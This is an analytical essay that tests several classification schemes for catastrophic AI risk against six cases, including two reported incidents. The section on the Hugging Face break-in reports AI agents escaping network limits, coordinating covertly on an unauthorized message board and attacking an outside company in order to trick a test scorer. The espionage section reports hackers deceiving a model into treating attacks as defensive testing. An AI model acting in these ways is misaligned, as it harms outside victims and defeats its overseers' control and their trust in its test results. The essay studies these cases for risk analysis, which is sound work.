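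This makes it impossible to calculate the total risk from the 24 estimates. If the 18 risks with at least a 10 per cent chance were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they all described parts of the same few scenarios, the total could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a total because they did not ask for one and the outcomes are probably correlated.

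### Who is exposed and who is responsible

For each of the 24 risks, the study's experts also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups of people and organizations from 1 to 5. Vulnerability covers how exposed a group is and how badly the harm would affect it. The experts judged different groups to be most vulnerable and most responsible. AI users and other affected people had typical vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but at most moderate responsibility ratings. Developers of general-purpose AI received 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies shared the highest responsibility ratings.

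A ranking by severity alone would miss this mismatch between those at risk and those in charge, which affects the choice of remedy. A developer has less reason to pay for a safeguard when the public receives most of the benefit. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability or compulsory insurance to make developers bear more of the cost of harm. They acknowledge that aviation and medicine have similar mismatches, but those industries have established rules and enforcement.

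The responsibility axis would be more useful if it were divided, because it combines whether a group ought to act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. A regulator with a clear duty but no technical staff might get the same score as a company with excellent staff and no legal duty. Readers could not tell from that score whether a group needs money for recruitment or a law requiring it to act.

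The experts agreed most about extreme vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues' main test for consensus was whether at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median. By their count, 81 per cent of the combinations of risk and group with a median of 5 (extremely vulnerable) reached consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of 3 (moderately vulnerable). This result is stronger than it looks, because only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, while answers of 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of 3.

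However, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons before the later rounds, so their consensus does not show that they would have agreed independently. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could resolve much of the disagreement about vulnerability. They are less hopeful about responsibility, because experts can agree on how a harm would happen and still disagree about who should be liable for it.

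## Six cases sorted by every scheme

No database contains enough catastrophes to test the categories, but anyone can sort a few cases by hand and see which ones each scheme keeps apart. These six cases are two real events and four hypothetical catastrophes:

- Hugging Face break-in: in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
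- Espionage campaign: in 2025, hackers used Anthropic's AI to spy on companies and government agencies.
- Deliberate release: one person designs a pathogen with the help of an AI tool and releases it, causing a worldwide pandemic.
- Laboratory escape: the same pathogen, designed with the same tool, escapes from a laboratory whose staff know it is dangerous.
- Production web: automated companies that trade with one another use up what people need to live.
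- Nuclear war: one state's AI gets so good at tracking another's missiles and submarines that the other state, afraid of losing them, strikes early in a crisis.

The AI tool in the two pathogen cases is an added assumption. Without it, the schemes for AI risks could not classify either case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards but should have had no access to the internet. Without anyone telling them to, they got around the restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

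The most detailed figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were not supposed to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

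Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI still says the search for answers was a primary motive, but agrees that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents attacking after they had the right answer. On all these accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

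Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

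People at OpenAI also made mistakes. One team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

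OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed on its questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR relied on AI to read the very long transcripts, and mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the AI's analysis but could not rule them out. The numbers of agents are probably about right, but the conclusions about motive depend more on the AI's reading of the transcripts.

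### The espionage campaign

People chose the victims of the espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

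Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The attackers had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Anthropic says the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, but does not say how many AI agents took part.

The motive was fairly clearly spying rather than sabotage, because the attackers used the AI to extract private data and sort it by intelligence value. Who they were is less certain to outsiders, because Anthropic's announcement gives no evidence for the attribution. If the attribution were wrong, the campaign would still be misuse, but any category that depends on a state's involvement would be wrong too.

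### Where each case belongs

In the table, "no place" means the scheme covers only much greater harm than the case involves. A dagger (†) marks a placement that a reasonable person could dispute. The last row uses risk profile names from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin's paper, which describes risks along seven dimensions.

| Scheme | Hugging Face break-in | Espionage campaign | Deliberate release | Laboratory escape | Production web | Nuclear war |
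|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability distribution | No place | No place | Easy mass destruction | Destructive incentives for powerful actors† | Accumulating small harms | Destructive incentives for powerful actors |
| Causal source | Accident | Misuse | Misuse | Accident | Structure | Structure† |
| Critical system | No place | No place | Human anatomy, among others | The same as for the release | Water, air and food | Food, through lost sunlight |
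| Spread mechanism | No place | No place | Biological replication, human networks, air and water | The same as for the release | Human networks | Air |
| Prevention failure | No place | No place | Weak limits on risky technology† | Lapses of skill, too few staff, weak inspection† | Weak regulation and cooperation | Unresolved political conflict |
| Origin, growth, endgame | No place | No place | Malicious, cascading, vector | Accident, cascading, vector | Commons†, cascading, habitat | Conflict†, leverage, habitat |
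| Accountability tree | No place | No place | Worse than expected† | Worse than expected† | Diffusion of responsibility | State weaponization† |
| Multiplicity | Single/multi | Single/single† | Single/single | Single/single | Multi/multi | Single/single† |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources | Rogue AI† | Malicious use | Malicious use | Organizational risks | AI race | AI race |
| Entity, intent, timing | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | Human†, intentional, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Human, unintentional, post-deployment | Other, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, unintentional†, post-deployment |
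| Seven dimensions | Cyber offence, but with AI as the entity, multi-agent and non-linear | Cyber offence, with humans as the entity† | CBRN | CBRN, but unintentional | Gradual loss of control | Geopolitical risk |

### Disputed placings

The Hugging Face break-in counts as an accident because OpenAI's systems behaved in ways that OpenAI did not intend, but nobody outside the company could have known that at first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, and Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Misuse would have been a sensible label during those five days, but a classification based only on which computers the attack had damaged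 would not have needed revision afterward.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk, the break-in could be classified as either rogue AI or an organizational failure. So could the breaches during Anthropic's tests, but the evidence for rogue AI is stronger in the break-in because OpenAI's agents recognized that they were attacking an outside company, whereas Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. OpenAI's missed warnings are still an organizational failure, and the company could correct its procedures without changing the model.

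Capability distribution has no obvious category for an accident at one laboratory. The danger is not hidden, since the staff know about it. The nearest precedent is the bomb test with a known chance of igniting the atmosphere. Bostrom puts that test under destructive incentives for powerful actors because the leaders had a reason to take the risk. A laboratory may also have reasons to continue dangerous research, though it is far less powerful than a state. Someone else might choose accumulating small harms, arguing that many laboratories each add a little risk.

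The accountability tree puts both pathogen cases in the same category because Critch and Russell ask about the creators of the AI technology, and the same company built the same tool in both cases. If the company expected a large benefit and no substantial danger, both cases are "worse than expected", whatever later happened to the pathogen. If the tool's users counted as creators, the release would be criminal weaponization, and the escape would be willful indifference because the laboratory knew about the danger but did not intend harm.

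The nuclear war is the hardest case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use AI's effect on nuclear deterrence as an example of a risk that fits neither misuse nor accident, so structure is the natural choice. But a government orders the strike and intends its effects, so misuse is also a defensible label. The case is similarly ambiguous under the accountability tree. A state built the tracking system for military purposes, which suggests state weaponization. But if the danger came from the combined systems of two rival states, no single group would be accountable, and the case would fall under diffusion of responsibility.

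The espionage campaign's classification is disputable mainly because information is missing. If many separate AI systems carried it out, its multiplicity would be single/multi. The repository's entity attribute is disputable for a different reason. People chose the targets, so "human" seems right, but a coder who gave more weight to the AI's share of the work could choose "other".

### Counting the pairs

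Six cases make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. A scheme separates a pair if it classifies both cases and puts them in different places. The last column gives the range of results when a classifier changes at most one disputed judgement.

| Scheme | Possible combinations | Pairs with a place for both cases | Pairs separated | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability distribution | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal source | 3 | 15 | 12 | 11–12 |
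| Critical system and spread | 21 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Critical system, spread and prevention failure | 84 | 6 | 6 | 5–6 |
| Origin, growth and endgame | 105 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability tree | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Multiplicity | 4 | 15 | 9 | 9–11 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources | 4 | 15 | 13 | 12–13 |
| Entity, intent and timing | 27 | 15 | 13 | 12–14 |
| Seven dimensions | 192 | 15 | 14 | 14–15 |

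The schemes built around large-scale harm have low counts mostly because of the two real events, which appear in nine of the 15 pairs. The four hypothetical cases make up the other six pairs, and each of these schemes separates at least five of them. Under capability distribution, the placing of the laboratory escape is disputed. Moving it from powerful actors to accumulating small harms would group it with the production web instead of the nuclear war, but would not change the total.

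Causal source does well for a single axis with three answers. It leaves only three pairs together:

- Hugging Face break-in and laboratory escape
- espionage campaign and deliberate release
- production web and nuclear war

### What a second axis separates

A grid separates two cases only if they differ on at least one of its axes, so combining axes helps when each separates some cases that another leaves together.

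The production web and the nuclear war fall into the same category by causal source but different categories by capability distribution. Preventing a production web would require rules that bind every company in many industries, and an institution to monitor how automated companies interact. To prevent the war, a few governments could agree to limit how much they track each other's submarines, or could build forces that would survive a first strike, but neither measure would address the risk from automated companies.

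The two pathogen cases show the reverse. They damage the same system and spread by the same mechanism, and the accountability tree and multiplicity also group them together. Causal source separates them, because the release is misuse and the escape is an accident. Checks on customers who buy DNA or use biological design tools could stop the lone attacker but not the escape, since the laboratory is a legitimate customer. The laboratory needs better training, more staff and regular inspections.

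Once the pathogen is spreading, however, the distinction matters much less. Limits on human contact, one of the six remedies Avin and colleagues classify, would slow the pandemic whether or not somebody released the pathogen on purpose. Axes that group the two cases together are more useful to a planner responsible only for the response.

The break-in at Hugging Face and the laboratory escape are both accidents, but the repository's entity attribute separates them because AI agents caused the first and people caused the second. OpenAI can train its agents to stop when a task seems impossible, and it says it is investing much more in monitoring their reasoning. Neither measure has an equivalent for a virus. Stronger containment would help in both cases, so classifying both as accidents still helps identify one useful remedy.

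The laboratory escape and the nuclear war fall into the same categories under capability distribution, multiplicity and the repository's three attributes, but they differ in causal source. Laboratory inspections would help prevent the escape, while arms control would help prevent the war.

Causal source and capability distribution together separate 13 of the 15 pairs, and adding the entity attribute separates one more. The remaining pair is the espionage campaign and the deliberate release. Both involve people who use AI to cause harm on purpose, and no scheme in the table separates them unless a classifier changes a disputed placement. The schemes that could distinguish a state's hackers from one person with a pathogen apply only to harms larger than those the espionage campaign caused. Chin's seven dimensions have no such limit, but none records whether a state is involved or what the attack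 damages.

This is a serious omission because the remedies differ. An AI company can close an attacker's accounts, as Anthropic did, but a state can pay for other tools or build its own. The state's targets need better defences, and other governments may need to respond with diplomacy or sanctions. Controls on biological materials and tools are more promising against the lone attacker. One more yes-or-no question, whether the user acts for a state, would separate the two cases. The accountability tree already includes a version of this question, but only for an AI technology's creators.

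### Axes that added nothing

Several axes separate no additional pairs among these cases. The repository's entity and intent attributes separate 13 pairs, and adding timing does not increase that number. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, the origin axis alone separates all six pairs of hypothetical cases, so the growth and endgame axes add none.

Intent, linearity and order separate 14 pairs of cases, as many as all seven of Chin's dimensions together, so the other four also separate no additional pairs. These three have 2³ = 8 combinations, compared with 192 for the full scheme. Intent separates the deliberate release from the laboratory escape, linearity separates the laboratory escape from the production web, and order separates the production web from the nuclear war.

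The prevention-failure axis in Avin and colleagues' scheme separates the two pathogen cases, but it separates no additional pair for a classifier who already uses both causal source and capability distribution. It can still help someone dealing with a particular case, because a government that knows only that the case was an accident cannot tell whether a laboratory needs more staff or better inspection. The pair count does not reflect this use, since it measures only whether a scheme keeps cases apart.

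### The cost of more axes

Sorting the six cases by all seven of Chin's dimensions takes 42 judgements, compared with six for causal source alone, and separates only two more pairs. Some of the extra judgements are also harder to make. Coding the break-in's intent, for example, requires deciding whether the relevant intention belongs to OpenAI or to its agents, while the label "accident" requires only that the system behaved in a way its developers did not intend.

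The number of cells grows much faster than the number of judgements. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' 105 cells contain only four of the six cases. Crossing every complete scheme in the table would create about 53 billion combinations, though many would be impossible or redundant because several schemes include intent. On the placings used here, the espionage campaign and the deliberate release would still share a cell, because none of the schemes' questions covers the difference that matters between them.

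The schemes for global catastrophes have a different kind of drawback, which is that they have no place for the two real events. These are the only cases with any evidence about what happened, and OpenAI calls one of them, the break-in, a "warning shot".

One could instead classify a larger version of each event, which is fairly easy to imagine for the espionage campaign. If the same group attacked power grids across the world, the attack would fall under destructive incentives for powerful actors when sorted by capability distribution, and it would no longer share every category with the deliberate release. But spies usually want their targets to keep working, so the larger attack would need a different motive as well as more victims.

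The break-in is harder to scale up to a global catastrophe. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, its origin would probably be an accident, since OpenAI foresaw enough danger to isolate the agents. The endgame is much less clear. "Agency" requires somebody or something that tries to reach everyone, but these agents were trying to pass a test. Anyone classifying the case would have to invent a reason for them to attack people, and the result would depend more on that invented reason than on what happened in July.

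### How the choice of cases affects the count

These counts illustrate how the schemes work and do not rank them. Causal source separates 12 pairs because the six cases happen to include two accidents, two cases of misuse and two structural cases. No axis with three answers could separate more, because even an equal split of six cases leaves three pairs together. If a third case of misuse replaced the nuclear war, the axis would separate only 11 pairs, and if all six cases were misuse, it would separate none.

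A different set of cases would favour different schemes. If the deliberate first strike and the bomb test that ignites the atmosphere replaced the two real events, capability distribution could place all six cases and would separate nine pairs instead of five. The count also gives every pair the same weight. Confusing the two pathogen cases could lead a government to fund the wrong kind of prevention, whereas nobody is likely to confuse a laboratory escape with a nuclear war, even if three of the schemes group them together.
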